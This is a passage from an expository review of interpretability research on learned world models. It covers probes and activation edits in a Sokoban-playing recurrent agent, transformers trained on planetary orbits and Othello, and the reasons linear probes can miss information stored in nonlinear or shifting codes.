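|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's direction, 3 × 3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box's direction, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box's direction, 3 × 3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is very weak because its only input is what the square holds, such as a wall or a box. The activations at that square can reflect much of the board after nine rounds of mixing between neighbours. Bush and colleagues also tried probes on blocks of up to 7 × 7 squares, and the larger blocks helped the baseline much more than they helped the hidden-state probes. But all these probes were linear, and an untrained DRC network shown the same games would be a better control for the mixing.

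The closest test in the paper uses probes on copies of the agent saved after every million steps of early training. The probes' scores rose quickly and then levelled off. But each copy's probes predicted that copy's own games, so the scores may have risen partly because the agent's behaviour became more orderly.

Another probe predicted the agent's action 1 to 10 steps ahead from a layer's entire cell state. It did only slightly better than a probe on the observation. The agent's plan therefore seems to record where each box will go but not when. The agent doesn't seem to store an ordered list of actions, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

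### More time to think

To see whether the plan develops, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. The board didn't change during these 15 ticks, but the probes' scores rose. Since no new information arrived, the rise must have come from computation. In that respect it resembles internal simulation, although the network was updating a plan rather than an estimate of something moving.

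These scores measure agreement with what the agent did later, so they would also rise if the agent were merely settling on a bad plan. To address this, Bush and colleagues built levels in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. To solve at least half of the levels with corridors of length 2, 6, 10 and 14, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps respectively. Each extra step let it handle four more squares of corridor, as one would expect if a plan grows back from the far end at a steady rate.

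Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC network and found that six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. They also noticed that the agent often walks in a circle before making a push that it can't undo. The decoded plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so the agent appears to have learned to use them as extra thinking time.

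### Changing the plan through the probe

A high probe score doesn't show that the agent uses the plan. Suppose a network keeps its plan in one group of activations and a cleaner copy in another that the rest of the network doesn't read. The probe will rely on the copy, so editing the hidden state along the probe's direction to encode a new route will change the probe's output but not the agent's behaviour. If the agent does take the new route, the probe's direction must overlap with activations that help control behaviour, which makes a successful edit stronger evidence than a high probe score.

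It is also more specific than erasing a memory, or than swapping the whole code as Bronars and colleagues did with their peg-inserting robot, because the experimenter predicts which new behaviour will follow. For the answer $k$ ("left", say), a linear probe has a vector $w_k$ of 32 weights. Bush and colleagues added this vector to the cell vector $g_{x,y}$ at a chosen square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

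The researchers designed 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and 200 in which it can push a box to a target by a short or long route. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. At every step, they added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent had used that square. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used random vectors of similar length.

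| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often. These levels have only two routes, so almost any disturbance along the short route may send the agent down the long one. The gap between the columns is the better measure, and it ranges from about 25 to more than 75 points.

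The best evidence that edits like these change the agent's plan, rather than only forcing its next move, comes from blocked-corridor levels. Without thinking steps, the agent solved none of the 200 that Bush and colleagues used for this test. They then added the vector for "the agent will enter here" at the mouth of the corridor, but made no edit along the probe directions for the box. When they did this in the second layer, the agent usually pushed the box out of the way and solved the level. Because the edit specified only the agent's path, the network must have computed what that path implied for the box.

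The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues set a harder test. They used difficult standard levels, chose the new direction at random and edited only the square where the box or agent currently was. Their edit moves the hidden state just far enough along the probe's weight vector $p$ for the probe's score to reach a chosen value $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)\,\frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}.$$

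They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

| Decoded quantity | F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box's direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent's direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case measure is lenient because it counts a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without getting a box stuck. Even so, a probe predicted the next box with an F1 of 74.2% while edits along its direction did almost nothing. The figures for the agent's direction are well below the 90% to 99% that Bush and colleagues obtained, but the tests differed. In their levels the agent was walking freely, and they edited the whole short path at every step. When an agent is pushing a box, the plan for the box largely determines where the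 agent goes.

### Reading the rules from the weights

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of the 2024 network, whereas probes and edits treat its calculations as a black box. Each layer has 32 channels, and a channel holds one activation for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by eye and found that 59 carried the plan, so the plan can be read directly, without a probe. For instance, a channel for rightward pushes is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

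To test these labels, the researchers wiped what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute the rest. Wiping the 59 plan channels cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Wiping 37 randomly chosen plan channels, to match the size of the second group, cut it by 41.3%. The agent thus depends on its memory even though it can see the whole board. Wiping the channels erases earlier work that the agent can't redo in the nine rounds of computation before its next move.

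The weights also show how the plan grows. In a channel for rightward pushes, some weights copy activity from each square to its right-hand neighbour, which is where a push to the right leaves the box. Each time these weights are applied, they extend the path one square further from the box. Other weights extend paths backwards from the targets, and weaker ones let a path change direction. Walls produce negative activity, which stops a path and can spread back along it, erasing it. When two paths for the same box compete, the more active one suppresses the other.

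Taufeeque and colleagues tested the role of the walls by making the negative activity near one wall positive. The network then planned a path through that wall. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had faded next to a square with negative activity. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for the next few moves, perhaps because negative activity serves other purposes there.

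Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers fix a failure. The network was trained on 10 × 10 boards, including the outer wall, and on much larger boards its paths faded before they joined up. Strengthening the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 20% let it solve one maze-like 40 × 40 level.

Whether this counts as a transition model depends on how strictly one defines the term. Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the weights represent part of one, which seems right, since the weights encode two rules of the game, where a pushed box will end up and that it can't pass through a wall. This is more direct evidence of learned rules than any probe score. The researchers also found the same kinds of channels and weights in four more networks they trained from different random starts.

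But the weights extend paths that the agent might take, and nobody has shown that the network can predict the whole board after an arbitrary move. The paper also can't explain how the agent switches between boxes, or why trivial changes to a level sometimes alter its plan. The network's design helped too, since it already passes activity between neighbouring squares and treats every square alike. The network had to learn during training which way each channel should pass that activity, whereas FloWM's developers built the shifts in by hand. In a blog post, *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush similarly concludes that the recurrent state of the network in the 2025 study is "not a true world model" but does enough to function as one.

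Planning also doesn't require carrying a plan from one step to the next. Bush and colleagues found similar plans in a Sokoban agent with 24 blocks of layers and no recurrence. Within a single step, the plan improved from one block to the next. Edits made using the probes could steer this agent too.

### When an edit does nothing

Cao (2026), in *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, applied the same approach to a task with two agents. The work is a small personal project published as a blog post, and its result was mixed. On a 9 × 7 grid, each agent had to reach a goal at the end of one of three corridors, and the agents lost points if they collided. Neither was told the other's goal. Cao trained a modified DRC network to control both agents and probed one agent's cell state for the corridor its partner was heading for. The probe's macro F1 rose from 0.344 at the start,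 which is about chance, to 0.903 by step 5.

Cao then added the probe's direction for a corridor to the cell state during a live episode. The agent's probabilities for its next action shifted slightly, but its route didn't change. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor shifted the probabilities more than a random vector did, 1.35 times as much.

The decoding result is weaker evidence than it looks that the agent inferred its partner's intention. The agent can see its partner, which may already be in or near its chosen corridor by step 5, and the post reports no observation baseline. Both agents also ran on the same weights, which Cao calls a massive confound. Still, the hidden state contained the information by step 5, so the failed edit may show something about how the agent uses it.

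Cao favors the explanation that the probe found the wrong direction. If the policy reads the partner's corridor along a direction $u$, adding a multiple $\alpha w$ of the probe's direction $w$ changes that reading by $\alpha\, u \cdot w$. This is zero when $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular, even though the probe's output still changes. Cao's network had 2,016 activations per layer, and in a space that large most pairs of directions are close to perpendicular.

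The Sokoban probes probably also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan, as Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2025. Edits through the probe for the agent's direction worked in 20.7% of cases at best, while edits to the agent-movement channels they identified worked in 53.2%. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from the 2024 study's hard levels and the later paper mostly used medium ones. For box movements, edits through the probe worked in 82.5% of cases and edits to the channels in 86.3%, so the probe for boxes had found nearly the right direction in the hidden state.

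An edit can also be the wrong size. Bush and colleagues found that small edits left the plan unchanged, while large ones pushed the activations outside their normal range and the agent stopped behaving sensibly. For a version of the agent with nine layers and one tick per move, they had to multiply the probe's vectors by 4. Cao reports only one edit size, a vector with about the same norm as the cell state. That is unlikely to have been too small, but it may have been too large to have only the intended effect.

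Redundant storage is harder to rule out. Suppose a network stores three copies of a belief, each +1 for "right" or −1 for "left", and acts on their average. If all three are +1, reversing one lowers the average to 1/3, which still means "right". The Sokoban network stores its plan for the boxes in 20 channels across three layers. It can also rebuild the plan from the board, and Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that it usually returned to a better plan once they stopped editing. Cao's agent could likewise have restored the correct belief by looking at its partner again.

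In the nine-layer agent, probes for the box's direction were slightly more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but edits at layer 6 were far more effective. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent revises its box plans only at layer 6, though it still represents them at layer 8.

Before a failed edit can suggest that the policy doesn't use the information, these explanations must be unlikely and the information should matter in the situation tested. Cao's agent had its own goal to reach, so its partner's corridor was relevant only when the two were about to collide. In other episodes, an edit that fully installed the false belief might still have left the agent's route unchanged.

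A better test would use only episodes where the agents are on course to meet, repeat the edit at every step and try edits of different sizes. If that failed too, the experimenter could keep the current observation but replace the agent's entire hidden state with one from an episode in which the partner had chosen a different corridor. The experimenter would then not have to find the right direction or all the copies. If the agent still behaved as before, it would probably be responding to where it sees its partner now, and the intention that the probe decodes would have little effect on its choices.

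## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the force law

The Sokoban network learned how boxes move in a game with simple, visible rules. The rule behind a planet's orbit is less obvious from the data, and a network can predict orbits well without it. The networks in these experiments were sequence predictors, mostly transformers, rather than policies, and were initially trained only to predict what comes next. A transformer carries no hidden state from step to step, but it can use all the earlier positions in its input, which is called its context. The question is therefore what the network computes from those positions, not whether it retains them.

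Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a star of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$:

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

Each observation contains only a position, so estimating velocity takes two observations and estimating acceleration takes three. A planet at the Earth's distance from the Sun accelerates towards it at about 39 astronomical units per year squared. If the Sun were four times as heavy, the acceleration at that distance would be four times as large. A single position doesn't distinguish the two cases, but on a circular orbit the planet would take a year to go round the lighter star and six months to go round the heavier one.

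Prediction requires much less. If a planet on a circular orbit turns through the same angle $\theta$ at every step, its next position is

$$x_{t+1} = 2\cos\theta\; x_t - x_{t-1}.$$

This continues the circle without using mass or force. Johannes Kepler predicted elliptical orbits from their geometry in the 17th century, before Isaac Newton explained them with gravity.

### Ten million solar systems

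In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each system had a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and one to ten planets that did not affect one another. Each sequence contained 1,000 observations, either a week or six months apart. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained the transformer to predict the next bin.

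On new solar systems, the model's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Compared with assuming the planet had not moved, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

### Which histories a network treats as alike

To find out whether this network had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues tested its inductive bias, the way a learner generalises when it has too little data to settle the answer. They fine-tuned the network, meaning that they trained it further, on a small new task whose answers depended only on the true state. They then checked whether it gave matching answers for histories that lead to the same state. (Their "world model" is just the mapping from histories to states, without the rules of change.)

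The test is easiest to follow in their lattice task, in which an agent moves along a line of up to five positions, starting at position 1. The histories "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled histories. A network that organises histories by position should give these two the same label, whatever the labels are. Repeating this with 100 random labellings gives two scores:

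$$\begin{aligned}\text{same-state score} &= P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{same state}),\\ \text{different-state score} &= P(\text{different answers} \mid \text{different states}).\end{aligned}$$

The researchers rescaled both scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A network has to do well on both, because it could get a perfect same-state score by always giving the same answer.

For orbits, the labels were linear functions of the planet's state, which consists of relative positions, relative velocities and masses. The transformer's answers were a poor match for those of a learner that received the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

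Vafa and colleagues compared five architectures on the lattice and the board game Othello, but they did not compare architectures on orbits. Mamba and Mamba-2 are recent designs that, like recurrent networks, carry a memory forward. Each cell below gives the score after training on next-move prediction, then the score of a network fine-tuned from random weights.

| Network | Lattice, same state | Lattice, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
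|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 0.57 / 0.35 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.23 | 0.80 / 0.99 |
| LSTM | 0.78 / 0.46 | 0.92 / 0.72 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.61 / 0.68 |
| Transformer | 0.48 / 0.27 | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.62 / 0.84 |
| Mamba | 0.57 / 0.26 | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.68 / 0.30 | 0.73 / 0.93 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.86 / 0.79 | 0.65 / 0.47 | 0.69 / 0.90 |

On the lattice, the LSTM did best and the transformer worst, so the poor result for orbits may not apply to recurrent networks. In Othello, training made all five networks worse at distinguishing boards, although their top predictions were legal moves more than 99% of the time. One reason is that different boards can allow the same moves, and training a network to predict moves does little to make it separate those boards. The trained transformer's different-state score was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and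 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the Othello networks on three practical tasks, such as judging which player has more tiles. They conclude that networks with a better inductive bias do better on new tasks. They summarise the bias as a ratio, the same-state score divided by 1 minus the different-state score, and report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97, without signs, between this ratio and accuracy. When recalculated from the published scores, the correlations are negative on all three tasks, at about −0.5, −0.7 and −0.96. An untrained recurrent network with an extreme ratio contributes a lot to these correlations, but they stay negative without it.

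Training on Othello games raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which player has more tiles from 75% to 96%, but its same-state score hardly changed and its different-state score fell. A network can therefore do poorly on the inductive-bias test and still have learned something useful about the state.

### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues next fine-tuned the orbit transformer to predict force. They used the planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points, scaled so that the largest force in each orbit was 1. The transformer predicted the force at the other points poorly. A simple learner given the true state did well with the same amount of data, basing each prediction on the forces at the two most similar labelled states.

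They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the force in about 9,000 systems with one planet each. To describe its predictions, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions and called each sample a galaxy.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
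| 1 | $\left[\sin\left(1/\sin(r-0.24)\right)+1.45\right] / \left(1/r+m_2\right)$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

The same search recovered Newton's law from the simple learner's predictions all five times, which is good evidence that the transformer's predictions did not follow the law. Vafa and colleagues add that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the evidence for that is much weaker. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set, so the search may have fitted different noise each time. If $m_1$ is in solar masses, as in the training data, it never exceeds 0.001, and the second formula gives 0.5403 for every planet, so it is not a law.

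The comparison with the simple learner was also uneven, because the simple learner was given the planet's mass $m_1$ and the transformer could not work it out from the positions. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, for the same reason that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. To compensate, the researchers included two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, from which the product $m_1 m_2$ for that orbit can in principle be calculated.

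Missing information about mass can't explain the whole failure. In our own solar system, scaling the forces removed the masses from the problem, and the predictions were still poor. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses. Two such bodies circle a common centre, and the heavier one stays closer to it, so their positions determine the ratio of their masses. The resulting formula was $m_1/e^r$, which is also wrong.

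In a smaller experiment, three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received ten force values for each of five solar systems and had to predict the rest. Most of their answers were poor, though the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces.

### Information that can be read but does not guide learning

A network can pass a probing test for a quantity and still fail the inductive-bias test, which measures whether the network generalises from a few examples as if it were using that quantity.

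Suppose one activation is 0.1 when a star is heavy and −0.1 when it is light, while another is 1 when the planet's orbit is wide and −1 when it is narrow. A linear probe fitted to orbits of every kind learns a weight of 10 for the first activation and 0 for the second, and identifies heavy stars perfectly. A new task has the answer 1 for heavy stars and −1 for light ones, but in its few examples all the heavy stars have planets with wide orbits and all the light ones have planets with narrow orbits. Many pairs of weights fit these examples. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the pair with the smallest sum of squares, about 0.10 and 0.99, which relies almost entirely on the width of the orbit. For a heavy star whose planet has a narrow orbit, the output is 0.10 × 0.1 − 0.99 = −0.98, which is wrong even though the probe would correctly identify the star as heavy.

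Vafa, Chen and colleagues' earlier paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), found a similar gap in transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes through Manhattan. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, and linear probes identified the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy. But when two routes reached the same intersection with the same destination, the networks often allowed different continuations. They scored between 0.05 and 0.50 on this test, where 1 is perfect. For the network trained on shortest routes, replacing 10% of its choices with random legal turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 8%.

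In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found the same gap for orbits. They repeated the 2025 set-up and compared several ways of obtaining the force from the transformer, testing each on 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training.

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 |
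| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The force was therefore much easier to read from the network than the 2025 experiments might suggest. The table has no score for an untrained transformer, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.91 came from learning to predict orbits. The symbolic regression also recovered only part of Newton's law, producing a $1/r^2$ term alongside a leftover expression in $r$ and $m_2$.

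Internò and colleagues argue that fine-tuning destroys the knowledge it is supposed to measure. After fine-tuning, individual units in the network's deeper layers tracked the planet's speed and distance less closely. The researchers attribute this loss to the fine-tuning data, which contained only stars of mass 1. But a network that sees only one star mass during fine-tuning can't learn from that data how force depends on the star's mass, so it could fail on other stars even if fine-tuning had destroyed none of its knowledge. The probe was trained on the original, more varied simulations. Fitting the probe and fine-tuning the network on the same labelled points would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

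### A shorter context

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the failure to how the transformer was set up and changed three things.

Liu and colleagues first examined the bins. A transformer represents each bin by a list of learned numbers, its embedding, and neighbouring bins start out with unrelated embeddings. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear readout of a bin's position from its embedding had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues call this a deal breaker because computing the force requires an accurate distance. That seems too strong, since Internò and colleagues could read the force fairly well from a network trained in the same way. Using far fewer bins improved the readout of position, and feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers removed the need for embeddings.

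With plain numbers, however, small errors built up when the network predicted many steps ahead, and simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed this. The network then predicted orbits better than the best version with bins, but it still did not represent force precisely.

The third change was to shorten the context from 100 positions to 2. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

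$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $a_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The two positions supply everything on the right except $a_t$, so the network has to compute it or something equivalent. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Linear probes showed the expected difference.

| Quantity | $R^2$, context of 2 | $R^2$, context of 100 |
|---|---|---|
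| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the network with the short context Newtonian and the other Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately, probably because averaging over many positions makes it less sensitive to noise. So the network that predicts better can be the one that represents force less precisely.

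This reply makes it unlikely that transformers are unable to represent gravity, but it doesn't overturn the original finding. Liu and colleagues used only probes and did not repeat the inductive-bias test, so they have not shown that either network would generalise from a few examples in line with Newton's law.

Their task was also easier because every star had the same mass. The current position alone therefore determined the acceleration, so a probe for force tested computation rather than the combining of information over time. In the 2025 data the star's mass varied, and inferring it takes at least three positions even without noise, so a context of 2 would not have worked. Half of those sequences also had observations six months apart, which is far too long for the approximation above because the Earth goes halfway round the Sun in that time.

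The labels "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" may also exaggerate the difference between the networks. When all stars have the same mass, the ellipse, the planet's position on it and its direction of travel determine the planet's velocity, so both networks could contain the full state in different formats. The original test used linear functions of position, velocity and mass as its new tasks. Because velocity is a complicated function of the ellipse's shape, a network that stored the ellipse might fail to learn such a task from 100 examples even if it had lost no information about the orbit. Adding tasks that are linear in the ellipse's parameters would show whether the transformer lacked a consistent representation of the state or had one in Kepler's terms.

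## Why a probe can miss information that is there

A test based on velocity can fail for a network that stores ellipses, and a probe on a recurrent policy can fail for similar reasons. If the probe scores no better than the observation baseline, the network may lack the quantity. But the network may also hold it in a form, a frame of reference or a part of the memory that the probe doesn't cover, or the experiment may have too little data to tell. Each of these causes can be checked separately.

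### Codes that use size

Suppose an activation $h$ is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal chance, and the target is whether its absolute value is 2. The activation determines the answer, but a linear regression has an $R^2$ of 0 because each answer is equally common on both sides of zero. A classifier with a single threshold, such as one that answers "yes" when $h$ is above 1.5, is right for at most three of the four values. A linear probe that also receives $h^2$, which is either 1 or 4, is right every time.

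Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found trained networks that store information in a similar way. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them in order. During repetition, each symbol the network produced became its next input. GRUs with 64 units repeated 97% of sequences without error.

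A version with two symbols, a and b, shows the method these small networks use. Each symbol has its own activation. The first symbol in the sequence adds 1 to its activation, and the second adds 0.4.

| Sequence | Activation for a | Activation for b |
|---|---|---|
| b, b | 0 | 1.4 |
| b, a | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| a, b | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| a, a | 1.4 | 0 |

The first symbol is easy to read because it is *a* whenever the activation for *a* is above 0.7. But as that activation rises, the second symbol alternates *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, so the best linear probe is right only 75% of the time. The network can still recover the second symbol because it outputs the first, receives it back as input and subtracts its contribution of 1. The second symbol's contribution is then the largest left in memory. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

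They fitted several probes to the memory at the end of the input. For comparison, they probed networks of the same size trained without feeding the outputs back in.

| Probe | Networks with feedback | Networks without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 89% |
| Small feedforward network | 4% | 95% |
| GRU without feedback | 25% | 98% |
| GRU with feedback | 98% | 100% |
| Probe designed for onions | 97% | 96% |

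These scores seem to count only whole sequences, since guessing a single symbol at random would already score 3%, so the linear probe may have recovered some individual symbols. But both it and a standard nonlinear probe missed most of the information the network could use. The probes that worked unpacked the memory step by step, as the network does.

A linear probe can miss information that these GRUs use, even though their output layer is linear, because the network applies that layer repeatedly and changes its memory in between. The same could be true of a recurrent policy with a linear output layer.

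Csordás and colleagues confirmed the result by changing the network's memory. They replaced one symbol with another by adding the difference between the two symbols' codes, scaled for the position. The network then output the altered sequence in 87% of cases. Swaps that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position or pair of neighbouring symbols worked at most 1% of the time.

The onion code may arise because the network has few units. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, far too many for 64 units to give each a separate direction. Linear probes recovered 89% of sequences from networks with 256 units and 99% from those with 1,024. Csordás and colleagues point out that an onion code also suits only a memory that the network reads in a fixed order. It would be less useful to a policy that needs an object's mass at unpredictable moments.

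Later work has found other nonlinear codes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists circles for the days of the week and spirals for numbers in language models, alongside many quantities that linear probes read well. Codes based on size may be uncommon in such models. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that probes given only the overall length of the activation vector scored near chance on every concept tested, while rescaling all vectors to the same length barely reduced accuracy. That rules out codes in overall length for those concepts, but the test would not detect an onion. In the table of two-symbol sequences, "a, b" and "b, a" have vectors of equal length, as do "a, a" and "b, b", so a probe given only the length could do no better than guess the second symbol.

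To check whether a linear probe has the wrong form, the experimenter can first add squares and products of activations to it. If the probe still misses the information, the experimenter can train a copy of the policy's later layers as the probe and let it run for several steps.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

A linear probe can also fail because the experimenter defines the quantity differently from how the network encodes it. The best-known case comes from Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any of the opponent's discs they enclose. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of moves, yet its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. They then trained probes to predict whether each square was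 black, white or empty.

Linear probes did little better on the trained network than on an untrained one, while nonlinear probes did far better. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move. The table gives accuracy at the best layer.

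| Probe and labels | Trained, 2022 study | Untrained, 2022 study | Trained, 2023 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 79.6% | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black or white | 98.3% | 74.6% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine or yours | – | – | 99.6% |

The labels matter so much because a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. Its colour therefore depends on whether two bits match, the disc's label and whose turn it is, and only a nonlinear probe can read that. The linear scores for black and white fit this explanation. About half the squares are empty over a typical game, so a probe that recognises empty squares and guesses the colours of the rest would score about 75%.

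Nanda and colleagues also added the "mine", "yours" and "empty" directions to the network's activations to change the board it represented. When they flipped a disc this way, the network's predicted moves contained 0.10 errors on average, judged against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The network therefore uses this representation of the board to predict moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports the linear code, even in a one-layer transformer.

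A probe can also miss information that a recurrent policy's memory contains. For instance, a probe could read the foraging agent's past positions along the arena's axes, but not relative to the direction it was facing. Similarly, a memory that contains the sine and cosine of an agent's heading determines the heading exactly, but a linear probe for the angle in degrees gets an $R^2$ of only 0.61. This is because the angle jumps from 180 to −180 as the agent turns past that point, while any weighted sum of sine and cosine changes smoothly.

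An experimenter should therefore probe for several versions of the target, such as position relative to the start, the goal and the agent's body. Fitting separate probes for different conditions also helps. In Othello, linear probes for black would have worked if the experimenters had fitted one on Black's turns and another on White's, because whether black is "mine" or "yours" depends only on whose turn it is.

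### Codes that move

A network may also represent a quantity in different activations at different times. Suppose a memory stores a velocity $v$ in two activations as $(v, 0)$, $(0, v)$, $(-v, 0)$ and $(0, -v)$ over four steps and then repeats. A separate linear probe for each step recovers the velocity exactly, but a single linear probe for all steps gets an $R^2$ of 0 because any weight that is right at one step has the wrong sign two steps later.

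Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, found directions that move in this way in a recurrent world model of two colliding discs. The model's memory has 192 numbers. In an earlier study, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026), they changed a disc's represented velocity by adding a single correction to the memory. The correction always lay within a fixed set of four directions. The model then predicted 12 steps of the altered future with no further observations or edits.

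The new study tracked the correction by running the model with and without it and subtracting one memory from the other. After one step, only 0.8% to 13.7% of the squared difference lay in the original four directions, depending on the network. Four random directions out of 192 would capture about 2%.

The correction had moved in a predictable way. The Jacobian $J_k$ is the matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes in the memory at step $k$ carry over to the next step. Chen and Liu multiplied the four original directions $U$ by the Jacobian of each step in turn:

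$$U_k = J_{k-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\, U.$$

These transported directions captured 86.9% to 97.4% of the difference after one step and 87.8% to 98.3% after twelve. The directions depend on what the discs are doing, so they vary between episodes as well as between steps.

This shows that the directions for changing a memory can move, but the study did not include a failed probe. It tracked artificial corrections, and the model observes velocity directly whenever a disc is visible. The model also uses one fixed nonlinear decoder to read both discs' positions and velocities from the memory at every step to make its predictions, so a correction can move while the readout stays the same. Most of the movement happened at the first step, when the model switched from receiving an observation to predicting without one, so the two modes might use different codes. Comparing later corrections with the directions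 at step 1 would test this.

Memory tasks give other reasons to expect codes that change over time. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) trained recurrent networks to recall a sequence of items and found that, at each step of recall, the item due next was the one aligned with the decoder. A probe with the decoder's weights could therefore miss an item until it was due. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) considers the possibility that a network stores objects by age, moving each one to a new set of directions at every step. A probe for "the object shown at step 3" would then have to read from different directions at each step.

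The usual check is to fit a linear probe at one step and test it at all the others. High accuracy at the fitted step and low accuracy elsewhere indicate that the way the hidden state encodes the quantity changes over time. Fitting a separate probe at each step can be misleading if the quantity changes, because the probes can extrapolate its current value from old information that the hidden state no longer updates. This problem doesn't arise for a quantity that stays fixed throughout an episode, such as mass.

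### The wrong part of the memory

An LSTM's output vector $h$ is a filtered version of its cell vector $c$:

$$h = o \odot \tanh(c),$$

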